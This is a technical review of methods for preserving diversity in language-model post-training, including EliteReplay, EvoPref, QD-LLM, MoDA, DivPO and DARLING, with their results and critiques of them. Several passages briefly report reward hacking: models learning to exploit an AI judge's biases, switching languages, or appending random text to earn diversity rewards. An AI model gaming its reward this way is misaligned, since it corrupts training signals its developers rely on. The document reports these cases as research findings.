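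Researchers could also learn a separate descriptor for each group. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) discusses a model that treats 1.46 million human judgments as the answers of one representative person, and notes that other groups, such as cultural ones, could be modeled separately. Separate models for individuals also seem feasible, since *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) adapted DreamSim to each of eight people using their judgments of only 100 images. A developer with several such descriptors could build an archive for each group, or keep an image if any group finds it different from the better images already stored.

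## EliteReplay: keeping varied solutions during reinforcement learning

An archive built by quality-diversity search can also serve as training data. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) uses one to keep a language model from losing good solutions while GRPO makes it more accurate. In tests on database queries, the model produced about 50% more distinct correct solutions than the best rival method and was about as likely to find at least one correct solution in many attempts.

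In the text-to-SQL task, the model gets a question and a description of a database, and it writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Software runs the query and compares its result with a reference query's result. Many questions have several correct queries. For example, to find the professionals who have never treated a dog, a query can exclude everyone who appears in the list of treatments, or match professionals to treatments and keep those without a match.

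### Why equally good solutions disappear

All correct queries earn the same reward, but training can still drift towards a few of them by chance, as it did in the route-finding experiment.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulated this drift with 300 possible responses, including two groups of correct responses that earned the same reward. In 832 of 900 runs, one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that the model would sample it less than once per update on average. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered over the next 200 steps. Training on a stored copy can bring back a solution that no longer appears among the samples, which a bonus for varied answers cannot do.

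### Building the archive before training

Moussa and colleagues trained on 5,000 questions about real-world databases from the BIRD collection and built the archive from 1,000 of them. The base model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, stayed frozen while they built the archive. It first answered each question eight times, and software kept the correct queries.

A larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, then reads up to 1,000 of these queries and lists 24 approaches, including some that none of the queries used. A query's cell depends on its approach and on structural features that software extracts, such as whether it joins tables or nests one query inside another.

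MAP-Elites runs separately for each question. The larger model suggests up to eight approaches that might work, and the software gives priority to those missing from the archive. The base model gets the question, a target approach and a stored query to vary. If the new query is correct, the software assigns it to the cell for the approach it actually uses. Each cell keeps only the shortest correct query.

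After eight rounds of eight attempts per question, the base model had written 72,000 candidates, and about half were correct. The number of filled cells had risen from 1,132 to 2,708. The final archive holds 1,500 queries for 780 questions, fewer than two per question on average.

### Replaying the archive during training

Each of the 100 training steps uses eight fresh answers to each of 128 questions, plus 128 stored queries. Training minimises

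0.95 · L_GRPO + 0.05 · L_replay

where L_replay is the average, over the stored queries in the batch, of

−(1/|y|) · log π(y | x)

Here x is the question, y is a stored query and |y| is its length in tokens. The replay loss falls as the model gives the stored queries more probability, and dividing by length keeps long queries from dominating the loss. After training, users sample from the model as they would from any other, without the archive.

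A replay weight as small as 0.05 can still matter. Suppose a question has three correct queries of equal length, and the archive holds one copy of each. All three earn a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. The ideal optimum of the combined objective therefore gives each a third of the probability, however small the replay weight is. Training won't reach that optimum in a hundred steps, but the replay loss only has to counteract random drift.

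### Counting correct answers and distinct strategies

Researchers often judge repeated attempts by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If n samples include c correct ones, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Post-training often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng et al., 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three tool-use benchmarks. On simulated shopping tasks, the base version of Gemma 4 31B solved 88% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the post-trained version solved 56%. The post-trained version solved 26% of tasks on every attempt, and the base version solved none that consistently. The base models were given a special prompt and more lenient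 software for reading their commands. The same help made the post-trained models worse, so the comparison used the better setup for each type.

Pass@k does not show whether the correct answers differ. Moussa and colleagues therefore also count unique correct strategies, which they call U@k. Software derives a query's strategy from its structure and ignores details such as the temporary names given to tables. It does not use the approach labels that guided the search, so EliteReplay is not graded by its own labels. If c_s of the n samples are correct and use strategy s, then

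U@k = Σ [1 − C(n − c_s, k) / C(n, k)]

where the sum covers all strategies.

Suppose two models each answer a question ten times and get six answers right. The first model's six correct answers all use the same strategy, while the second model's use three strategies twice each. Both have a pass@3 of 1 − 4/120, or 0.967. The first model's U@3 is also 0.967, but the second's is 1.6, because each of its three strategies contributes 1 − 56/120, or 0.533.

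Strategy retention is the share of the base model's correct strategies that the trained model still produces. Moussa and colleagues measured it with 128 samples from each model, on questions where the base model had at least two correct strategies. Even an unchanged model would usually score below 100% on a fresh set of samples. A strategy with a probability of 1 in 128, for example, appears at least once in 128 new samples only 63% of the time.

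### Results on database queries and mathematics

The researchers compared EliteReplay with plain GRPO and three methods meant to preserve diversity or raise pass@k. MaxRL gives hard questions more weight, DPH-F penalises drift from the base model on questions that model already answers reliably, and SetPO rewards answers that make a group more varied in meaning. They tested all models on new BIRD questions and on Spider, a similar dataset whose databases were not in the training data.

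| Measure | BIRD: best other method | BIRD: EliteReplay | Spider: best other method | Spider: EliteReplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | about 56% | 52.5% | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| Pass@128 | 73.7% | 74.8% | 86.9% | 93.2% |
| Distinct correct strategies in 128 samples | 6.2 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Base model's strategies retained | 39% | 62% | 37% | 60% |

On BIRD, the untrained base model had a pass@1 of 25.3% and a pass@128 of 73.6%. EliteReplay therefore doubled accuracy on a single attempt without losing coverage over many attempts. However, its pass@1 was near the bottom of the range for trained models, so a user who wants one answer would do slightly better with another method. The weakest of the other methods retained 34% of the base model's strategies on BIRD and 30% on Spider.

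EliteReplay's advantage is smaller on effective diversity, which takes into account how often each strategy appears. U@128 counts a strategy fully even if it appears only once in 128 samples. Effective diversity measures how much two random samples differ in structure, and counts the pair as zero if either is incorrect. On BIRD, EliteReplay scored 25.9% on this measure and the best other method scored 23.4%, so many of the extra strategies are probably rare.

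Some also differ only slightly. For the question about professionals and dogs, Moussa and colleagues list five strategies and note that two of them only add structure around a third. Others return the same result only on the test database. For a question about the three highest-rated television series, one query takes the first three rows, while another takes every series whose rating is among the top three. If two series tied for third place, the first query would return three series and the second would return four.

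The reference answers are another source of error. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples in a subset of BIRD's development set, which Moussa and colleagues used for testing. One reference query included kindergarten in a count of pupils in grades 1 to 12. When a reference is wrong, a query that makes the same mistake can count as a correct strategy. All the methods were scored against the same references, so these errors probably do not explain the gap between 9.1 and 6.2 strategies, but they do make the difference of about one point in pass@128 hard to interpret.

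Although the training data contained only database queries, EliteReplay unexpectedly raised pass@1 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from the base model's 28.3% to 35.5%. Three of the other methods lowered it to between 25% and 27%. With many attempts, EliteReplay stayed within one percentage point of the base model. Moussa and colleagues suggest that replay may limit forgetting by acting as rehearsal. On this test they measured only whether answers were correct, so the result does not show that the model kept its variety of mathematical strategies.

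### How much comes from the search

To separate the effect of search from that of replay, the researchers built a second archive from ordinary samples. The base model again wrote 72,000 queries for the same 1,000 questions, but without being given target approaches or stored queries to vary. The researchers then trained in the same way with 1,500 of the correct queries. They also tried fine-tuning on the searched archive and then running GRPO without replay.

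| Training | Pass@128 on BIRD | Distinct correct strategies in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the searched archive, then GRPO | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary samples | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| GRPO with replay of the searched archive | 74.8% | 9.1 |

GRPO alone produced 3.0 strategies. Replaying ordinary samples raised this to 7.4, above MaxRL's 6.2, and adding search raised it to 9.1. Replay alone therefore provided nearly three quarters of the gain over GRPO. The archive had to be used during GRPO, because a model that saw it only beforehand ended up no more varied than one that never saw it.

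Search made the archive more diverse. On questions with at least two stored queries in both archives, two queries for the same question used different strategies 66.2% of the time in the searched archive and 45.5% of the time in the ordinary one. Search made a bigger difference without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning alone on the searched archive gave a pass@128 of 74.6% on BIRD, about 8 or 9 points above the ordinary archive, but neither archive raised pass@1 above 37%.

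The 72,000 candidates add substantially to the roughly 102,000 answers that GRPO itself generated over the 100 steps. Search also needs the larger model to label solutions and propose approaches. A developer could reasonably start with ordinary samples and add the search only if rare strategies matter.

Li and colleagues' method, TAR, draws 128 answers to each mathematics problem from the base model, without a search, and stores up to three correct ones whose embeddings are far apart. It replays a stored answer only if the answer has become less likely than under the base model, and replays it more strongly the further its probability has fallen. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged a pass@1 of 41.2% with this rule and 38.5% with constant replay. Constant replay kept the answers more varied, mainly because it kept the model close to where it started. EliteReplay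 shows a similar trade-off, with pass@1 on BIRD falling from 53.4% to 50.3% as the replay weight rises from 0.02 to 0.15.

In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) also have the user choose descriptors, but they reward differences between an agent's attempts during training instead of storing an archive.

### Questions with two meanings

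The ambiguity test comes closest to showing why a user might care about variety. It uses AmbiQT, a benchmark from *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023), which altered Spider's databases so that each question has two valid readings. For example, a request for the average earnings of all poker players could mean calculating the average from individual earnings or looking up an average that the database already stores.

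Moussa and colleagues drew 128 samples for each of 500 questions and counted the questions whose samples included a correct query for each of the two readings. Before training, the base model covered both readings on 37.0% of the questions. GRPO reduced this to 4.2%. EliteReplay covered both on 27.0%, compared with 14.2% for the next best method.

This result is more impressive because the archive did not store alternative readings. Each BIRD question has one reference query, so the software normally rejects a query that follows a different reading. About 87% of AmbiQT's questions are ambiguous because two tables or columns have similar names. For example, a question about singers could refer to a table called "artist" or one called "performer". Queries that differ only in such a name would usually share an archive cell. Replay seems to have slowed the model's loss of variety in general,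 including in ways the descriptors did not cover. The comparison of searched and ordinary archives was on BIRD, so it does not show whether search contributed to this effect.

Few users will read 128 queries, and with eight samples even the base model covered both readings on only 10.3% of the questions. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, instead train a model to list the possible readings in one response, with a query for each. They describe this as a form of Overton pluralism. Their 4-billion-parameter model covered every reading on 49.1% of AmbiQT's questions, but about four in ten of the listed queries matched no valid reading. The coverage figures are not directly comparable because they used a different base model and a larger set of questions. Listing the readings together is more useful for someone who asks once, while EliteReplay suits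 software that draws many samples and sorts them.

### What carries over to essays and opinions

The replay loss works on any text, so a developer could store essays instead of queries. The reward would be a bigger obstacle, because correct queries all receive a reward of 1, while a reward model might score essays on car-free streets differently depending on their position. For example, it might give 0.9 to essays arguing for exemptions, 0.8 to those for broad expansion and 0.7 to those for keeping current access. Replay would then have to counteract a consistent bias towards exemptions as well as random drift.

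The replay loss is essentially a forward KL penalty with the archive as its fixed target. With one stored essay of equal length per position and a replay weight of 0.05, all three positions keep some probability at the optimum, but exemptions get about 78% of it, nearly the same as in the earlier forward KL example. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could strengthen the push towards exemptions. Moussa and colleagues tested one model on tasks with a checker, so nobody knows how well replay would work here.

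There is also no program to decide which essays should enter the archive. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) replaces the checker with a judge that compares responses, then repeats each comparison with the order swapped to reduce bias from the order in which they appear. That may be good enough for role-playing, the task in its experiments. On a political question, a judge biased towards one side could keep good statements of the other side out of the archive.

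Mathematics is an intermediate case, because software can check the answer but cannot easily identify the strategy. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, had people judge whether pairs of correct solutions used the same strategy. GPT-5.2 agreed with the final human labels on 85% of the pairs, while the judges agreed with one another on 80%. Measures based on wording and embeddings did much worse. By these measures, rewording a solution could make it look more different than changing its strategy did.

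Training on such measures did not make the model's approaches more varied. Among 16 correct solutions, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B used 1.96 distinct approaches on average, and GRPO reduced this to 1.76. Three methods that rewarded varied embeddings, wording or equations reduced it further, to between 1.51 and 1.57. When Lee and colleagues used the AI judge's diversity assessment as the reward instead, the model learned to exploit the judge's biases and did not broaden its approaches.

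EliteReplay avoids part of this problem because it uses the labelling model only before training, so the model being trained cannot learn to fool it. The search could still fill the archive with essays that exploit the judge's mistakes, as happened with QDAIF. But an archive of 1,500 short texts is small enough for people to read and correct before training.

To measure the result, researchers would need a definition of difference that suits the purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares models' mathematical solutions with a set of strategies that people coded by hand, and researchers could similarly list residents' positions and arguments about car-free streets. *RISE-RL* (2026), a method for creative writing, instructs its judge to look for differences in voice, perspective, organisation and imagery but not to require different themes, so the judge could miss a loss of views.

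## EvoPref and QD-LLM: evolving model adapters and prompts

EliteReplay trains its model by gradient descent and uses evolution only to collect examples. Two systems from 2026 instead evolve what steers the model. EvoPref evolves small additions to the model's weights, and QD-LLM evolves part of the prompt. Both report more variety than the methods they were compared with. However, EvoPref's archive sorts models by how well they score, so it does nothing to preserve any particular view, and its main comparison may be between a whole archive and single models.

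### How EvoPref works

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, start from Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose own weights never change. They evolve adapters of a common type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Developers normally train B and A by gradient descent. EvoPref instead changes them at random and keeps the changes that score well.

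The search begins with 32 adapters with small random weights and runs for 50 generations, each of which goes like this:

1. Every adapter answers the same 256 prompts. A reward model scores helpfulness and a safety classifier scores harmlessness. Accuracy on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, serves as the honesty score.
2. The software multiplies each of the three scores by 10 and rounds down, which gives the adapter's cell in a 10 × 10 × 10 archive.
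3. Pareto ranking decides which adapters become parents.
4. Mutation adds random noise to a parent's weights. With a probability of 30%, crossover also mixes in an adapter from the archive.

Pareto ranking compares solutions on several scores without adding them up. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (Janmohamed, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition: one solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose three adapters have the same honesty score. The first has 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.76 for harmlessness, the second has 0.72 and 0.95, and the third has 0.70 and 0.74. The first two both dominate the third, but neither dominates the other, so they share the top rank. Among adapters of equal rank, EvoPref favours those whose scores are far from their neighbours'. The archive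 also uses dominance, replacing the adapter in a cell only with one that dominates it.

Crossover averages the two parents' matrices separately:

A′ = γA₁ + (1 − γ)A₂ and B′ = γB₁ + (1 − γ)B₂

where γ is a random number between 0.3 and 0.7. This keeps the child the same size as its parents, but it doesn't average what the parents do. At γ = 0.5, the child's update is

B′A′ = ¼ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

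and the last two products belong to neither parent. In an extreme case, two adapters with identical effects can cancel out, because (−B)(−A) equals BA while the average of A and −A is zero. Crossover still seems to help in practice, since removing it lowered coverage from 82.5% to 79.0%.

### What the coverage and collapse figures measure

All methods had the same budget of 48 GPU-hours. The table gives medians over 30 runs. ORPO is a gradient method similar to DPO, SMS-EMOA is another evolutionary algorithm that optimizes several objectives, and RewardBench is a benchmark of preference judgments.

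| Method | Preference coverage | Collapse rate | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1% | 23.3% | 74.9% |
| ORPO | 70.0% | 20.6% | 75.0% |
| SMS-EMOA | 78.2% | 14.1% | 74.8% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 11.0% | 75.5% |
| EvoPref without its archive | 71.2% | not given | 73.1% |
| Random search | 68.8% | not given | 71.3% |

Guo and colleagues define preference coverage as the share of 50 prompt clusters on which accuracy exceeds 60%. They don't define accuracy, but it is presumably how often the model agrees with raters about which of two answers is better. If so, coverage measures how many subjects a model handles acceptably, and a model with only one view on each can score 100%. For example, if most raters prefer exemptions for car-free streets, a model that always favours exemptions will do well on a cluster about city planning, while one evenly divided between the positions might not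 reach 60%.

The collapse rate is the share of prompts with more than 90% "template similarity". This seems to measure style, so answers that take three different positions in the same format would probably count as collapsed.

Neither definition specifies which models' answers count. An EvoPref archive holds 187 adapters on average, while ORPO produces one model. The paper's cost comparison lists the outputs as "100+ models" and "1 model", but the paper never explains how it calculated a single coverage figure for an archive. If the researchers pooled the adapters' answers, part of the coverage gain came just from having more models. For example, two adapters that each cover 35 of 50 clusters, with 30 in common, cover 40 together. Pooling them raises coverage from 70% to 80% without making either adapter broader. The drop to 71.2% without the archive is ambiguous for the same reason. The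 archive may help the search, or removing it may just leave fewer adapters to pool.

A fairer test would compare one set of models with another. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis by EvoPref's first author, reports such a test, though for a different design also called EvoPref. This version uses Llama-3-8B and rewards adapters for a high reward score and for behaving differently from one another. The thesis measures coverage on a grid of 75 kinds of behaviour. One DPO model covered 34.7% of the grid, 28 DPO models trained from different random seeds covered 54.3%, and 28 evolved adapters covered 81.7%. About two fifths of the gap between one DPO model and the evolved set therefore came from having 28 models. The remaining gain is still large, although the search may have had an advantage because it directly rewarded differences in behaviour. The average reward was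 lower for the evolved adapters (0.83) than for the single DPO model (0.88).

The evidence for the first version's claim to lose no quality is weak. It beats ORPO on RewardBench by only half a point. It leads by more on honesty and safety, but the 100 TruthfulQA questions that guided the search are also in the final test, and the same family of safety classifier both guided the search and judged the results.

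It is also surprising that this search works as well as it does, because each adapter has about 6.8 million numbers and the search evaluates only 1,600 adapters in total. ESSA (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) also aligns language models without gradients, but it makes the problem much smaller by evolving only the singular values of the adapter matrices, a short list of scaling factors. In EvoPref's tests, random search already reached 68.8% coverage, higher than DPO. Mistral-7B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions, so much of every method's score may come from this starting model. A replication should include the starting model in its results tables, since EvoPref's tables don't.

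### Cells made of scores

EvoPref's archive differs from QDAIF's in what its cells stand for. QDAIF's cells are kinds of text, while EvoPref's are combinations of quality scores.

If one adapter always argues for broad expansion of car-free streets and another always defends current access, but both score 0.83 for helpfulness, 0.88 for harmlessness and 0.54 for honesty, they belong in the same cell, and the archive keeps only the one that arrived first. Pareto ranking doesn't prevent this loss, because it also uses only the scores. Conversely, two adapters that write nearly identical answers get separate cells if one scores 0.79 for helpfulness and the other 0.80. With 256 prompts, a harmlessness score near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance alone could move the same adapter to a neighbouring cell on the next batch.

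The archive does preserve a range of trade-offs. Guo and colleagues classify 34% of the archived adapters as mainly helpful, 28% as mainly safe and 38% as balanced. A company that runs a service for children could pick a very cautious one. The adapter chosen for safety gave safe responses to 93.8% of adversarial prompts, compared with 89.7% for ORPO, and scored 74.8% on RewardBench. Being able to choose how cautious the model should be is useful, but preference collapse, the loss of minority preferences, is a different problem. A reward model trained on pooled preferences could still push every adapter towards the majority's position.

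Defining cells by scores makes more sense when the developer cares about the scores themselves. In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) evolved models with three skills: coding, operating a computer system and querying databases. They used each skill in turn as the quality measure and the other two to define the cells. The search produced hundreds or thousands of models, but the researchers merged the best model for each skill into one before comparing it with other methods. This made the comparison like-for-like and discarded the variety, which was only a means to a better single model.

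An archive can preserve both behaviours and trade-offs by keeping a small Pareto front in each behaviour cell. The multi-objective MAP-Elites algorithm does this, and *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) extends it to archives without a grid. For car-free streets, each position would have its own cell, which could hold both a cautious adapter and a more forthcoming one. This would require measuring the position each adapter takes, which EvoPref never does. The thesis version measures behaviour using text embeddings reduced to three numbers, which may track topic or style better than stance.

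### A coverage formula that does not give the stated result

Guo and colleagues support their results with a formula for the share of "preference modes", or distinct ways of satisfying preferences, that an archive should find:

1 − exp(−μT / (gᵐ c))

Here μ is the population size, T the number of generations, gᵐ the number of cells and c the average number of cells per mode. The paper uses μ = 32, T = 50, gᵐ = 1,000 and c = 4, and reports a predicted coverage of about 0.80, close to the measured value. But with these values the exponent is −1,600/4,000, or −0.4, so the formula gives 0.33, or 0.80 if c is left out.

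The position of c also looks wrong. If new adapters landed in cells at random, a mode occupying four cells would be easier to find than a mode occupying one, so c should multiply the exponent instead of dividing it. The prediction would then be 99.8%. Random landings would also fill about 800 of the 1,000 cells, but the archives filled only 187.

The formula gives a lower bound of 0.33, which is consistent with the measured coverage of 82.5% but offers little support for it. The two figures also measure different things. Under the same theory, a gradient method finds one mode out of about 50, or 2%, whereas DPO's measured coverage was 67.1%. Guo and colleagues describe the analysis as motivation, not a guarantee, and the case for EvoPref has to rest on the experiments.

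### QD-LLM: evolving the prompt

QD-LLM evolves a prompt embedding and changes no weights in the model or in adapters. The embedding consists of eight vectors of 4,096 numbers each, placed before the ordinary prompt. The model processes them as if they were tokens, but they need not match any real word. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B, so QD-LLM steered a model with 70 billion parameters by adjusting about 33,000 numbers.

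Each archive entry in QD-LLM pairs a text with the prompt embedding that produced it. A text's cell depends on its behaviour, measured by an embedding of its meaning and by features designed for the task. For example, the archive can keep both a recursive program and a loop-based one for finding the elements two lists share. Some mutations change the prompt embedding at random. In others, QD-LLM tries small changes in eight random directions, estimates how each one shifts the measured behaviour, and then moves the embedding towards a chosen part of the archive. To reduce the effect of lucky scores, it compares medians of three evaluations and regularly rechecks a tenth of its elites.

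| Task and measure | QDAIF | QD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: QD score | 18.6 | 26.3 |
| Programming: share of cells filled | 28% | 41% |
| Creative writing: QD score | 44.8 | 63.3 |
| Creative writing: share of cells filled | 37% | 52% |

Without prompt evolution, QD-LLM still had a QD score of 22.1 on programming, so nearly half of its improvement over QDAIF came from other changes, such as the descriptors.

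QD-LLM and QDAIF may also differ in cost, even though each had a budget of 500 evaluations. The QD-LLM paper reports 590 model calls for its method and 620 for QDAIF, and concludes that QD-LLM is more cost-effective. But it also states that each targeted mutation takes nine additional calls and that the search uses one 35% of the time, which adds about 1,575 calls over 500 evaluations. If each additional call cost as much as an ordinary one, QD-LLM would have a lower QD score per dollar than QDAIF.

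The developers also tested whether the variety was useful for training. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on 500 programs from each archive and tested it on unseen programming problems. The model solved 68.2% of them after training on QD-LLM's programs and 63.0% after training on QDAIF's. The benchmark has only 164 problems, so the difference is nine problems at most, and it may come partly from better programs rather than more varied ones. Still, this is a more practical test than counting filled cells, and the result fits EliteReplay's finding that a varied archive makes better training data than ordinary samples.

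### Keeping many adapters and choosing one

The adapters take up little storage. In *PopuLoRA*, which evolves adapters for programming (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026), the shared base model takes up tens of gigabytes and each adapter tens of megabytes. Existing software can serve users of different adapters in the same batch. Guo reports that the 28 adapters in the thesis add 2.6% to the size of the base model and that switching between them adds about 8% to response time. All 187 adapters in an average EvoPref archive would add a little under a fifth to the base model's size.

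Testing the adapters takes more work because each one is in effect a separate model that could fail in its own way. Guo and colleagues advise developers to inspect the archive's members before deployment, which means about 187 safety reviews instead of one.

The developer also needs a rule for assigning adapters to users. Guo suggests using a profile of the user, a small classifier run on the prompt, or a weighted mixture of adapters. Results for the best adapter on each test are weak evidence of how well such a rule would work. Creus Castanyer and colleagues call that kind of selection "not a deployable selection rule" because it requires already having the test scores, and they use the population's average as their main result.

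The router, the component that picks adapters for each token, may matter more than evolving the adapters. Kumaresan (2026), in *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures*, tested the two separately in a small model with 150 million parameters and 16 adapters. A better router accounted for the whole improvement in predicting text, while replacing weak adapters with mutated copies of strong ones made the predictions slightly worse. The experiment had only three runs per setting and did not measure diversity, but it is a reason to try ordinary training with a good router first. Li et al. (2026), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, take roughly that approach, combining LoRA adapters with routers to serve 200 different weightings of users' objectives.

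A router needs information about how the adapters differ. It could use EvoPref's scores to send a question about medicines to a more cautious adapter. But the scores don't show which adapter defends current access to the streets, so somebody would first have to question all 187 adapters and label their positions.

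## MoDA: rewarding difference without an archive

MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment) needs only one model, whereas EvoPref has to store a population of adapters and QD-LLM an archive of prompts. During training, the model answers each prompt under six numbered roles, and an answer earns a reward for differing from the other five if its quality passes a threshold. In tests, this made answers much more varied without lowering average accuracy. But the reward measures distance between texts, so all six answers could still take the same side.

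### Six roles and a threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which introduced the method, borrows from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by competing or cooperating. In this method, the agents are all the same model, distinguished only by a line in the system prompt such as "You are role 1" or "You are role 2". The researchers preferred numbers to personas because choosing personas would have meant deciding in advance which perspectives matter.

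Each answer's reward is

quality + 100 · gate · distance − penalties

The distance is (1 − cosine similarity)/2, computed between the embeddings of the answer and the nearest other answer in the group. If the distance were averaged over the group instead, two near-copies could both score well because of a single outlier. The penalties apply to answers that are too long, in the wrong language or badly formatted.

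The gate is 1 if the answer's reward model score s reaches a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. Before training, the starting model answers the prompt five times, and those scores set the threshold:

τ = lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

The quality term is proportional to tanh((s − τ)/σ), where σ depends on the gap between the average and lowest of the five scores. The term is negative when s is below the threshold τ and levels off when s is well above it.

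Suppose the starting model's five answers about car-free streets score between 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.7. If α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.65. Let σ be 0.1 and the quality term run from −1 to 1. To keep the example short, only three roles answer. One argues for exemptions, one for broad expansion, and one writes a sea shanty about a lost tram. The first two answers have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The shanty has a similarity of 0.2 to the first and 0.3 to the second.

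| Answer | Score | Distance to nearest | Reward with the threshold | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | 0.9 | 0.10 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Broad expansion | 0.8 | 0.10 | 10.91 | 10.91 |
| Sea shanty | 0.2 | 0.35 | −1.00 | 34.00 |

With the threshold, GRPO converts the rewards into advantages of about 0.71, 0.70 and −1.41, so training makes both serious answers more likely. Without it, the advantages are −0.70, −0.71 and 1.41, so training teaches the model to write shanties.

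Something similar happened in the paper's tests. One variant added distance to quality with a weight of 10 and no threshold. When it answered under its roles, it got 5.7% of the questions right on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 71.6% for MoDA.

Once an answer passes the threshold, improving its quality adds little to its reward. In the example, a higher score could add at most 0.1 to the reward for broad expansion, while moving it 0.01 further from its neighbour would add 1. So MoDA searches for answers that are good enough and different, whereas MAP-Elites searches for the best answer of each kind.

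### DivPO and DARLING

Two methods from 2025 had already combined quality and difference. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which pairs of answers DPO learns from. Ordinarily, the preferred answer has the highest reward and the rejected answer has the lowest. In DivPO, the preferred answer is the most unusual of the high-scoring ones, and the rejected answer is the most ordinary of the low-scoring ones. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that it contains rare words, or that an AI judge picks it out.

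In one test, models invented random people with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The number of different values for each attribute averaged 54.1% of the number of valid personas after DivPO, and 8.5% after ordinary DPO. The paper describes this as 45.6% more diversity, but the difference is 45.6 percentage points, a more than sixfold increase. In another test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with a reward 6.4% lower. When the starting model wrote whole paragraphs from those words, the gain in distinct words shrank to about 4%, at nearly equal quality.

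*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DARLING, a method that rewards diversity during reinforcement learning. A trained classifier judges whether two answers mean the same thing, and the algorithm multiplies each answer's reward by the share of the other answers that differ from it. Suppose a group contains two answers for exemptions with scores of 0.9, one for broad expansion with 0.8 and one for current access with 0.7, and the classifier treats answers as the same if they take the same position. Each answer for exemptions differs from two of the other three, so its reward falls to 0.6, while the two rarer positions keep their full rewards of 0.8 and 0.7.

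In large groups, the pressure would balance when r(1 − p) is the same for every position, where r is the position's score and p is its share of the answers. That gives about 41% exemptions, 34% broad expansion and 25% current access. Multiplying assumes that scores are positive. If a bad answer scored −1, its penalty would be smaller if it duplicated another answer than if it were original.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted distinct answers on NoveltyBench. The starting model averaged 5.28, ordinary GRPO 2.08, DivPO 4.34 and DARLING 5.49. DARLING also had the highest win rates in quality comparisons. On competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model, DARLING beat GRPO by 3.5 points on pass@1 and 7.6 points on pass@128. Part of the gain in distinct answers came from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, which MoDA keeps,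 DARLING averaged only 3.35.

A model can easily exploit a reward for difference. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences in mathematics, the model often switched languages or commented on how hard the problem was. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that earned its reward with a correct answer and then added random text. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewarded diversity only in correct answers, and found that rewarding it in all answers made them very long and much less accurate. MoDA's threshold applies the same idea to open-ended prompts, where software cannot check whether an answer is correct.

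### Results on Qwen3-8B

MoDA produced 40 different shades in a hundred answers to a request for a shade of blue. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, produced 18, and a prompting method that varies answers with random strings produced 16.

The larger tests drew ten answers to each prompt and used several measures of variety. SBERT diversity is the average cosine distance between the answers. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. To calculate it, put the similarities between all n answers into a matrix K, find the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n, and take

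exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Their Vendi score is 1 if they are identical, 2 if their similarity is zero, and 1.38 if it is 0.8. As more kinds of answer are added, the score also keeps growing after average distance has almost stopped increasing. Going from four equally common, unrelated kinds of answer to eight doubles the Vendi score but raises the average distance only from 0.75 to 0.875.

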